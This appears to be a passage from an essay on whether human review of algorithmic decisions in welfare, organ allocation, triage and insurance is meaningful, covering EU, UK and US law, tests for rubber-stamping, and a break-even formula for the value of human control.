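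### The moral crumple zone

When such a system fails, the person who signed is the easiest to blame. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) bases the idea in its title on several well-known accidents involving complex automated systems and the media coverage that followed. As EPIC, a network of ethnographers in industry, summarises the argument, a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, while the human operator of an automated system absorbs the blame and protects the technology.

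Software controls a modern airliner for most of a flight, but American regulations and courts hold the pilots responsible throughout (Slate, 2016). Pilots at least have long training and the authority to take over, whereas a benefits clerk may have neither the time nor the information to intervene.

Green describes a case from Detroit, where police wrongly arrested a Black man after a facial recognition system matched him to a crime. The companies behind the system blamed the officers, and the police chief blamed "sloppy, sloppy investigative work". The officers could have investigated more carefully, but the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. He and the companies had also chosen to use it in a city with a large Black population, even though such systems were known to be less accurate on Black faces.

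There were people in Detroit who could fairly answer for the choice of system, so this is not one of Danaher's responsibility gaps. Attention to the officers made it easier for those people to avoid answering for it. A hospital that makes a surgeon sign for a ranking they can't examine gives the ranking's designers the same way out. It would be fairer to hold the surgeon responsible for judging whether the liver suits the patient, and the designers responsible for the ranking.

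### Green's argument against relying on oversight

Green examined 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents that call for human oversight of government algorithms. He defines oversight as a person's judgment at the moment of a particular decision. Twenty of the documents restrict decisions that are "solely" automated, 14 emphasise human discretion, and seven require human input to be "meaningful".

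Restrictions on "solely" automated decisions are the easiest to evade, because an agency can add a person who approves everything. Discretion gives people real power, but they often use it badly. Policies that call for "meaningful" oversight require a reviewer to be able to disagree with the algorithm, understand it and consider all the relevant information. Green argues that none of this reliably improves decisions, partly because automation bias persists even when people are told to check. He concludes that most evidence is against relying on people to catch an algorithm's mistakes.

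His second objection is that oversight makes bad algorithms easier to adopt. An agency can praise an algorithm for being more objective than its staff, then answer critics by pointing out that staff make the final decision. Austria's employment service, for example, praised its algorithm's precision but described it as only a "second opinion".

*State v. Loomis* contains a similar contradiction. The Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a risk score in sentencing as long as they kept their discretion, and it upheld Loomis's sentence partly because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. But a score that must not change any sentence cannot improve sentencing, so there would be no reason to use it.

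Green would therefore make institutions justify an algorithm before they use it. In the first stage, the agency would write a report on whether the algorithm suits the decision. Some uses would be banned however accurate the software was. For the rest, the agency would consider how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is. A trustworthy algorithm could make most decisions that need little discretion. If a decision needs a lot of discretion and the algorithm is untrustworthy, people should decide alone. In the mixed cases, people would keep deciding alone unless tests showed that the algorithm helped them.

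If the agency wants people to oversee the algorithm, it must show that they can. Green suggests laboratory experiments, first with members of the public, because those experiments are quick and cheap, and then with the professionals who would use the system. After adopting the algorithm, the agency would keep tracking overrides, including any differences between racial groups.

In the second stage, the public or an elected body would have to approve the report. Green's model for cities is Cambridge, Massachusetts, where departments need the city council's approval before they use surveillance technology. National agencies could publish a proposal, invite comments and explain how they responded.

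The proposal puts responsibility on the people who choose the system, and Elish's argument leads to the same conclusion. But Green's survey predates the Colorado child protection trial, which found that social workers chose better with a score, and Green acknowledges that staff in Allegheny County caught many faulty scores. This evidence supports his demand for testing more strongly than it supports his general pessimism about people.

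His starting point also favours existing human decisions too much, since people can die while a better algorithm is delayed. A fairer rule would require the agency to test its present method as well. An elected body's approval can also be a formality if its members do not understand the long technical reports they approve.

### Better tests than the override rate

European and British guidance suggests treating a decision as solely automated if the reviewer agrees with the algorithm too often. Green objects that this test encourages harmful overrides. The test would also penalise accurate software, because if an algorithm is right in 98% of cases, a perfect reviewer would change only 2%.

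In an invented example, two officials each review 1,000 recommendations, of which 20 are wrong. The agency has altered another 50 cases so that the recommendation is clearly wrong, and has not told the officials which ones.

| | Attentive official | Inattentive official |
|---|---|---|
| Changes to the 1,000 real cases | 20 | 20 |
| Real errors corrected | 16 | 0 |
| Right recommendations overturned | 4 | 20 |
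| Planted errors caught, out of 50 | 40 | 1 |

Both officials have an override rate of 2%, but the planted errors immediately show the difference between them. Airports use the same method when they project images of weapons onto X-rays of passengers' bags. Even a test with only 30 planted errors can be informative, because an official who noticed 10% of errors would miss all 30 only about 4% of the time. Someone who catches none is therefore probably noticing fewer than 10%.

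The agency has to intercept these cases before they affect anyone. The errors should also resemble those the algorithm makes, since a doctor who notices a patient's age listed as 400 may still miss an outdated test result.

**Time per case** is easier to measure, because most systems already record it. A very short time can prove that nobody reviewed the case, since no doctor can read a medical file in 1.2 seconds. A long time is much weaker evidence of a review, because the official may have been doing something else. Checking whether reviewers spend longer on complicated files than on simple ones is more informative.

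An agency can measure the algorithm's influence by having staff judge a random sample of cases before they see its recommendation. Suppose staff agree with the algorithm in 80% of these cases, but in 98% of similar cases where they see the recommendation first. The recommendation then seems to change their decision in about 18 of every 100 cases. That influence may be good. If later results show that the algorithm was usually right where it and the staff differed, the staff were right to defer to it, and the agency should ask what their review adds. If the algorithm was often wrong in those cases, the staff are giving up sound judgments.

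Reviewers also need to see the facts behind a score and the original records, which the Allegheny workers had. An auditor could check whether reviewers made the decisions themselves, rather than just repeating the score, by picking some decisions and asking which facts mattered and what new fact would have changed the result.

Finally, the auditor should check whether reviewers can change a result in practice. A written right to override means little if supervisors reverse most overrides or the agency disciplines staff for them. Targets like the one Potter describes at naviHealth are strong evidence against real control, even if every employee can technically enter a different answer.

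Passing all these tests would show that a person really takes part in the decision, but the agency would still have to compare outcomes to learn whether that person improves it.

### European law: Article 22 and the AI Act

Article 22 of the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly serious effects. It makes exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, based on explicit consent, or authorised by a law with suitable safeguards.

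In their official guidance, European data protection authorities say that a rubber stamp does not take a decision outside Article 22, even though a literal reading would exempt the decision because a person took part. They want oversight to be more than "a token gesture" and to be carried out by someone with the authority and competence to change the decision.

The EU's Court of Justice narrowed the loophole further in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German company that scores people's creditworthiness. A bank had refused a woman a loan after receiving her score. SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied the score and that the bank had made the decision. The court ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the woman would have had no effective protection, because the bank could not explain the score and Article 22 would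 not have covered SCHUFA, which could.

The same reasoning could apply to a welfare agency that almost always follows a risk score. The clerk's signature would not help the agency, because the software's score would already count as the decision. But the court did not say how strongly a reviewer must draw on a score for this to apply, and a reviewer who follows an accurate score after careful thought may also draw on it strongly. The agency could still use the score if a law authorised it and provided safeguards.

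In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changing Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's digital laws. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that this would turn a prohibition with limited exceptions into a more permissive rule. According to EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus*, a draft compromise between member states then dropped the change. The existing wording therefore stays unless the final negotiations bring the change back.

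The AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems, including those that public authorities use to decide who gets essential benefits and those that triage emergency patients. Under Article 14, developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard or reverse its output. Organisations that use the systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

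Those duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the AI part of the Digital Omnibus postpones them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as benefits and triage, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws cover. Digital Policy Alert (2026) records a provisional agreement on 7 May 2026 and a European Parliament vote on 16 June. IAPP's *Unpacking the EU Digital Simplification Omnibus* (2026) gives 1 August 2026, the day before the original deadline, as the date the amendment was expected to take effect.

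A rubber stamp would go against the purpose of Article 14, but an agency might still satisfy much of it on paper. It could buy software with an override button, train its staff about automation bias and give them authority they never use. The article does not require the agency to measure whether staff catch errors. A regulator could reasonably argue that staff who catch none do not oversee the system effectively, but would need something like the planted-error test to prove it.

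### Britain's test of meaningful involvement

Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 addresses rubber-stamping more directly. Under rules in force since February 2026, a decision counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. Anyone assessing this must consider how far the decision relies on profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict things about someone. A clerk who approves every score therefore does not exempt the decision from the rules, though the Act leaves the details of what counts as meaningful to later regulations and guidance.

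The Act is also more lenient about automated decisions. In most cases an organisation may let software make serious decisions alone, provided it tells people about them and lets them comment, contest the result and obtain human intervention. Stricter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive information such as health data, which would include most medical allocation. Elsewhere, an agency has less reason to pretend that a person decided, because it can openly automate the decision and assign staff to contested cases. That would be an improvement only if those staff do more than approve the software's answer.

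### American rules requiring a clinician

Several American states have passed laws about algorithms in health insurance since the reports on Cigna and UnitedHealth. The laws differ in how easily an insurer could satisfy them with a signature.

Under California's law, in force since January 2025, only a licensed physician or another competent health professional may refuse care as medically unnecessary. Any algorithm must take account of the patient's own medical history and must not replace the professional's decision. Signing refusals in batches without opening a file would be hard to reconcile with these rules, but the law sets no minimum review time or test of attention. Texas has a seemingly stricter rule, which bans insurers' reviewers from using an automated system to make a refusal "wholly or partly", but a reviewer could still follow a score closely and describe it as background information.

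Since July 2026, Arizona law has required a medical director to personally review each refusal on grounds of medical necessity, use independent medical judgment and not rely solely on a recommendation from any other source. A doctor who rubber-stamped 50 refusals in ten seconds would plainly break this law.

Enforcement will matter at least as much as the law's wording. Many states already required a doctor's review when Cigna built PxDx. A former executive told ProPublica that colleagues had thought the system might be in "a legal gray zone", but the company's lawyers approved it. Maryland's insurance regulator told reporters that doctors who rubber-stamped the software's output would have trouble complying with state law. Outsiders learned how quickly the doctors were working only because reporters obtained internal spreadsheets. A regulator that routinely collected time records and independent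 appeal results could have noticed much sooner.

State rules of this kind generally don't apply to Medicare Advantage, the private plans for older Americans at issue in the UnitedHealth and Humana cases, because federal law governs those plans. Federal rules also require a physician or other suitable professional to review any refusal made on medical grounds before the plan issues it. Like the older state laws, they don't specify how a patient could find out whether the reviewer did more than sign.

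## Calculating when human control is worth its cost

A regulator that can tell a real review from a rubber stamp still has to decide whether the review is worth having. Human reviewers can correct errors and keep donors' trust, but they also overturn good recommendations and take up staff time. A break-even calculation adds up these effects and shows which facts and values the decision depends on, though it cannot settle the moral questions.

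### The break-even formula

The calculation compares a human final say with letting the algorithm make the same case decisions alone. The human is worth keeping when:

n × r × [p × g − (1 − p) × h] − n × k + L + D > 0

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| n | Number of cases |
| r | Share of recommendations the human overrides |
| p | Share of overrides that help |
| g | Average gain from an override that helps |
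| h | Average harm from an override that does not |
| k | Staff cost per case |
| L | Outcomes kept because people trust a system with a human in charge |
| D | Value of a human decision for its own sake |

The first part is the net effect of the overrides. If they do more harm than good, L and D have to make up for that loss as well as the staff cost.

Every term in the calculation must be in the same unit. For liver allocation the natural unit is years of life, so the health service has to convert staff costs into the life-years that the money would gain elsewhere. If a review costs £50 and another clinic could gain a life-year for £20,000, the money spent on 1,000 reviews would gain 2.5 life-years there.

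### An invented organ example

Suppose a country allocates 1,000 donor organs a year and doctors have the final say. They override 10% of the algorithm's recommendations, and 40% of these overrides help. Each helpful override gains 2 life-years, and each of the others loses 2. For now, k and D are zero.

1,000 × 0.1 × (0.4 × 2 − 0.6 × 2) = −40 life-years

On these figures alone, the country should take the final say away from the doctors. But suppose that doing so would reduce donation by 1%, or 10 organs, and that each organ provides 8 life-years. The country would lose 80 life-years, so L is 80 and leaving the final say with the doctors would save a net 40 life-years. The two options break even if donation falls by 0.5%.

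Such a small fall matters because an override only changes who gets the organ, which puts 2 life-years at stake, while a lost donation loses all 8. The answer also depends on the doctors' skill. If only 30% of their overrides helped, the overrides would lose 80 life-years and cancel out the benefit of trust.

### When the human changes nothing

If the doctors approve every recommendation, r is zero and overrides do no harm. The sum then rises from 40 to 80 life-years, so nominal human control seems better than giving humans a real final say.

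But the doctors now correct nothing, and L depends on donors believing that they do. Suppose that exposure would cut donation by 4%, or 320 life-years, while openly removing the doctors would have lost only 80. Compared with open removal, the pretence saves 80 life-years if it stays secret and loses 240 if it comes out, so on average it does worse once the chance of exposure passes 25%. Even if the chance were lower, the health service would be getting people's organs by misleading them. It could not claim much for D either, since nobody is really deciding.

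r can also be zero when the doctors examine every case and the algorithm happens to be right each time. Planting errors in the algorithm's output would test whether the doctors are examining the cases.

### Cheaper ways to keep trust

A positive sum means only that the doctors are better than the algorithm alone. Another arrangement might keep most of the trust and lose fewer life-years. Suppose the country publishes its allocation rule and lets patients correct their records and appeal while they wait. These measures keep three quarters of the trust benefit and lose 5 life-years to mistaken appeals.

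| Arrangement | Effect of changed decisions | Trust kept | Total life-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm alone | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Doctors have the final say | −40 | 80 | 40 |
| Algorithm with published rule and appeals | −5 | 60 | 55 |

Appeals are the better option here as long as they preserve more than 45 of the 80 life-years, or about 56%. Nobody has measured that share for organ donation. The job seekers in the hiring experiment valued an appeal and a human decision separately, which suggests an appeal would preserve some of the trust but not all.

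Accuracy may also protect trust. In their British study, Dong and colleagues also asked how replacing public servants with each AI system would affect trust in the government. The loss of trust was more closely related to how many extra claims the AI wrongly refused than to how much time it saved. A government might therefore keep some of L by improving the algorithm.

### Putting a value on D

Setting D to zero assumes that a human decision has no value beyond its results, which many people would reject. But giving D a number can put a price on human decisions. If the health service values them at 40 life-years and treats £20,000 as the cost of a life-year, it has priced them at £800,000. Someone who holds human dignity sacred would see that as a taboo trade-off. Weighing dignity directly against patients' lives is closer to a tragic trade-off, because both values may be sacred.

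American regulators face the same difficulty, since they have to compare costs and benefits even when a rule protects something like dignity. In *The Limits of Quantification*, Sunstein (2014) recommends asking how large the unpriced benefit would have to be to justify the cost. One of his examples is a rule requiring rear-view cameras in cars. The Department of Transportation expected it to cost $546–620 million and to bring measurable benefits of $265–396 million. The department went ahead anyway, partly because the victims were often small children, sometimes run over by their own parents. It had to judge that the unmeasured benefits, including sparing parents that anguish, were worth roughly $200 million or more, but it did not have to price them exactly.

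In the organ example without L, a committee must decide whether 1,000 human decisions are worth at least 40 life-years, or one life-year for every 25 patients. It can do that without naming an exact value. Sunstein also suggests looking for upper and lower bounds, and for comparable cases where a value already exists. For example, a hospital could consider what it already spends on dignity, such as on private rooms for dying patients.

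Using surveys to estimate D can count the same benefit twice. In *Public Attitudes on Performance for Algorithmic and Human Decision-Makers*, Bansak and Paulson told about 9,000 Americans how well different decision-makers performed, then had them choose between them for bail and bank loans. When performance was equal, respondents preferred humans on average, largely because some believed that humans do better in the real world. A group of about the same size believed the opposite and leaned towards algorithms. Someone who wants a human because they expect fewer mistakes is valuing better outcomes, which the formula already counts.

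Bambauer and Risch asked over 4,000 Americans about decisions such as a traffic fine or a place in a clinical trial. When error rates were unknown and everything else was equal, 65% chose a human, but many switched once the algorithm was cheaper, faster or more accurate. People also tended to stay with whichever decision-maker the survey had first assigned them. Some of the value people seem to place on human decisions may therefore be a preference for the existing arrangement.

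### Formal models of who should decide

The formula uses the same average figures for every case and treats human skill as fixed. Researchers have built more detailed models of how to divide decisions between people and AI, but most measure only an arrangement's accuracy or its payoff to an organisation.

Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, count only whether each decision is right. In the formula, this means g equals h, and k, L and D are zero. They prove that when the AI is more accurate than people, and people never reject an answer that matches their own, giving people the final say improves accuracy only if more than half of their overrides are right. They then examine seven sets of clinical results in which clinicians made a diagnosis, saw the AI's answer and made a final decision. The figures below are calculated from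 their counts.

| Task | More accurate alone | Recommendations overridden | Overrides that were right | Final accuracy compared with AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bleeding risk, from endoscopy | AI | 22% | 37% | −5.6 points |
| Heart traces | AI | 21% | 41% | −3.6 points |
| Knee scans | AI | 29% | 45% | −3.0 points |
| Small-bowel inflammation | AI | 16% | 48% | −0.5 points |
| Ulcerative colitis | Clinicians | 21% | 60% | +4.3 points |
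| Spinal X-rays | Clinicians | 28% | 69% | +10.4 points |
| Colorectal lesions | Clinicians | 15% | 74% | +7.3 points |

The clinicians improved on the AI only where they were already better than it. Most of the AI systems were simulated, and only the last two tasks used real ones. The threshold of one half would also change in organ allocation, where the harm from a bad override can exceed the benefit of a good one.

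Humans don't have to review every case. In *The Algorithmic Automation Problem*, Raghu, Blumer and colleagues (2019) start with a fixed budget of human effort and ask which cases should get it. They tested this on photographs for diagnosing diabetic eye disease. Doctors made errors in about 5.5% of cases and the algorithm in 4%, but dividing the work well between them reduced the error rate to about 3.5%. The algorithm made no errors on roughly 40% of the images, so doctors could skip those, and several doctors could review each difficult one.

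Raghu and colleagues also let a planner treat a machine's error as worse than a human's. This resembles D but leads to a different policy. Even a very large penalty on machine errors gives no reason to involve a doctor in cases where the algorithm makes none. Only someone who values the human decision itself, whatever the result, has a reason to involve a doctor in those cases.

Their model takes human error rates as given, but people may behave differently once they see an AI's answer. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, measured this with online volunteers who judged whether statements were true. The researchers recorded how often people were right at each level of AI confidence, and used this to predict the results of other arrangements. In an August 2026 version they made predictions for a newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol:

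| Who decides | Predicted accuracy |
|---|---|
| AI decides every case | 86.4% |
| People decide every case after seeing the AI's estimate | 83.0% |
| People decide only the 13.9% of cases where the AI is least sure | 86.7% |

The best arrangement improves on full automation by about 0.4 percentage points, so people would have to judge roughly 35 statements for each additional correct answer. With GPT-4o, the older model in the original experiment, they would have to judge about 20. Unless L or D is large, a review is worthwhile only if it costs less than a thirty-fifth of the value of a correct decision. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) derives a similar limit on the cost of a review. The figure of 35 does not apply to hospitals, because a transplant surgeon knows far more than an online volunteer, but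 the same calculation would work there.

The human's effort may also depend on who has authority. Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020), in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, model a worker who prepares less carefully when the AI will probably decide anyway. A better AI can therefore make its human reviewer worse, and an organisation may prefer a less reliable AI to keep its staff alert. Agarwal and colleagues did find that people's effort fell when they saw the AI's estimates, but only by 9–11%. If the worker wants something different from the organisation, more effort may not be enough to justify giving them authority. Suppose a doctor favours their own patients, and their preferred choice is worth 70% of the best one to the health service. In the model, an AI that finds the best choice at least 70% of the time should have authority however hard the doctor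 works.

Two other models concern what the human knows. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) examines people who treat AI advice as independent when it rests partly on evidence they have already used. For example, a surgeon worried by a blood test may become more confident in that concern when the software agrees, although the software relied on the same test.

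In *When Should Humans Step In?*, Tan, Sagan and colleagues (2026) propose asking people about particular factors within a case. The best factors to ask about are those where the AI cannot predict the person's view and that view helps predict the outcome. In a test on 3,408 papers submitted to an AI conference, human views on three of ten aspects predicted the reviewers' scores almost as well as views on all ten. A language model had extracted those views from the reviews themselves, so the method would probably do less well in practice. For a liver offer, the method would mean asking the surgeon about a new infection but not about a blood result that the software already has.

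*Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty* (2026) treats authority as a matter of degree, taking a weighted average of the AI's recommendation and one from a validated process. That could help a hospital divide a budget between departments, but it doesn't work when two patients need the last intensive-care bed, because only one can have it.

A calculation based only on accuracy would favor removing the doctors in the organ example, because it omits the donations that their presence protects.

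### Organs, triage and welfare

Five features of a decision largely determine the terms of the formula. The time available affects both the cost of a review and its quality. Reversibility affects how much harm a bad override does, and private information affects how often overrides help. Without agreement on the goal, nobody can tell whether an override helped or hurt. How much the decision depends on public trust determines L.

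| | Organ allocation | Emergency triage | Welfare eligibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time available | 45 minutes to answer a British liver offer | Minutes | Days or weeks |
| Reversibility | None after the transplant | Staff can change the order, but a missed emergency may do permanent harm | An appeal can restore payments but not a lost home |
| Private information | Little when ranking strangers, more when judging an offer | The nurse can see and question the patient | The claimant may know facts missing from the records |
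| Agreement on the goal | Weak: urgency or years of life | Fairly strong: the most urgent first | Strong where the law is clear, weaker in unusual cases |
| Dependence on trust | High, because donors can withdraw | Lower, because patients usually still come | Moderate, because eligible people may not apply |

In organ allocation, p should be higher for a surgeon answering an offer than for someone reordering a national list. The large L for the ranking is a reason to publish the rule and offer appeals before considering human control. Until people agree on the goal, a health service can't tell whether choosing a younger patient over an older one belongs under g or h.

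In emergency triage, how often overrides must be right depends on their direction. Suppose that correctly moving a patient up the queue does 20 times as much good as needlessly moving one up does harm. Upward overrides then break even if 1 in 21 is right, or just under 5%. The stakes are reversed when a nurse moves a patient down, so just over 95% of those overrides must be right. A hospital could therefore let one nurse raise a patient's priority but require a second opinion to lower it. This would fail if nurses raised so many patients that the urgent ones had to wait.

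A welfare agency has time for review but may spend it on the wrong cases. Suppose software refuses 200 of 1,000 claims, and officials review each refusal at a cost of £60. They correct 20 wrongful refusals, with each correction worth £3,000 to a family, and mistakenly reverse 8 sound ones at a cost of £1,500 each. The net benefit, after review costs, is £36,000. If they also reviewed the 800 approvals and changed nothing, they would spend another £48,000. L and D would have to justify spending £60 on each approved claim.

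Delay is another drawback of review. On average, Dong and colleagues' American respondents would accept a wrongful refusal rate 2.4 percentage points higher to get a decision one week sooner, and their British respondents would accept one 5 points higher. A review that adds a week would have to lower the rate by at least that much to satisfy them. The two studies covered different benefits and waiting times, so neither figure is a general measure of how much accuracy people would give up for speed.

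### Objections to the calculation

Some people will object to putting a price on rights. Henderson and Brennan-Marquez argue for human judgment even when machines are more accurate, so for them D is a limit on what the state may do, not a quantity. Sunstein accepts that human goods differ in kind, but thinks regulators can't avoid giving dignity some value when they choose a policy. *Virtue Analysis*, a reply to Sunstein, calls cost-benefit analysis "a cold tool" but welcomes break-even analysis as a way to include such values.

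An agency can respect a right by applying it before calculating anything. If claimants have a right to be heard by a person before losing a benefit, the agency should rule out every system that doesn't provide such a hearing and compare only the rest. A doctor's final say over organs is harder to treat as a right of this kind, because other patients lose years of life as a result, whether or not anyone calculates the loss.

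A second objection is that L is a guess, which is true, but the break-even point shows how accurate the guess has to be. In the British survey on liver allocation, 10.5% of respondents said they would be less likely to donate if AI were used. If about one in 21 of them acted on this, donation would fall by 0.5% and the organ example would break even. The true fall could plausibly be larger or smaller. In such cases, Sunstein would have an agency state what information is missing and what conditions would justify its policy. L could even be negative, since human control can also damage trust, as it did in Germany when doctors manipulated the waiting list.

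The formula also adds up gains and losses regardless of who receives them. If overrides gave 60 life-years to privately insured patients and took 60 from patients who had spent years on dialysis, the sum would be zero. An agency should therefore publish the result for each group as well as the total. Human control can also help disadvantaged groups. In the Colorado child protection trial, it made investigations fairer than the algorithm alone would have. Grimon and Mills estimated that it also narrowed gaps in children's health, but that difference could be due to chance.

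Averaging can also distort D, because claimants are warier of AI than other people but made up only about a fifth of Dong and colleagues' representative American sample. The agency could calculate D separately for claimants and for the taxpayers who fund the reviews, then justify the weight it gives each.
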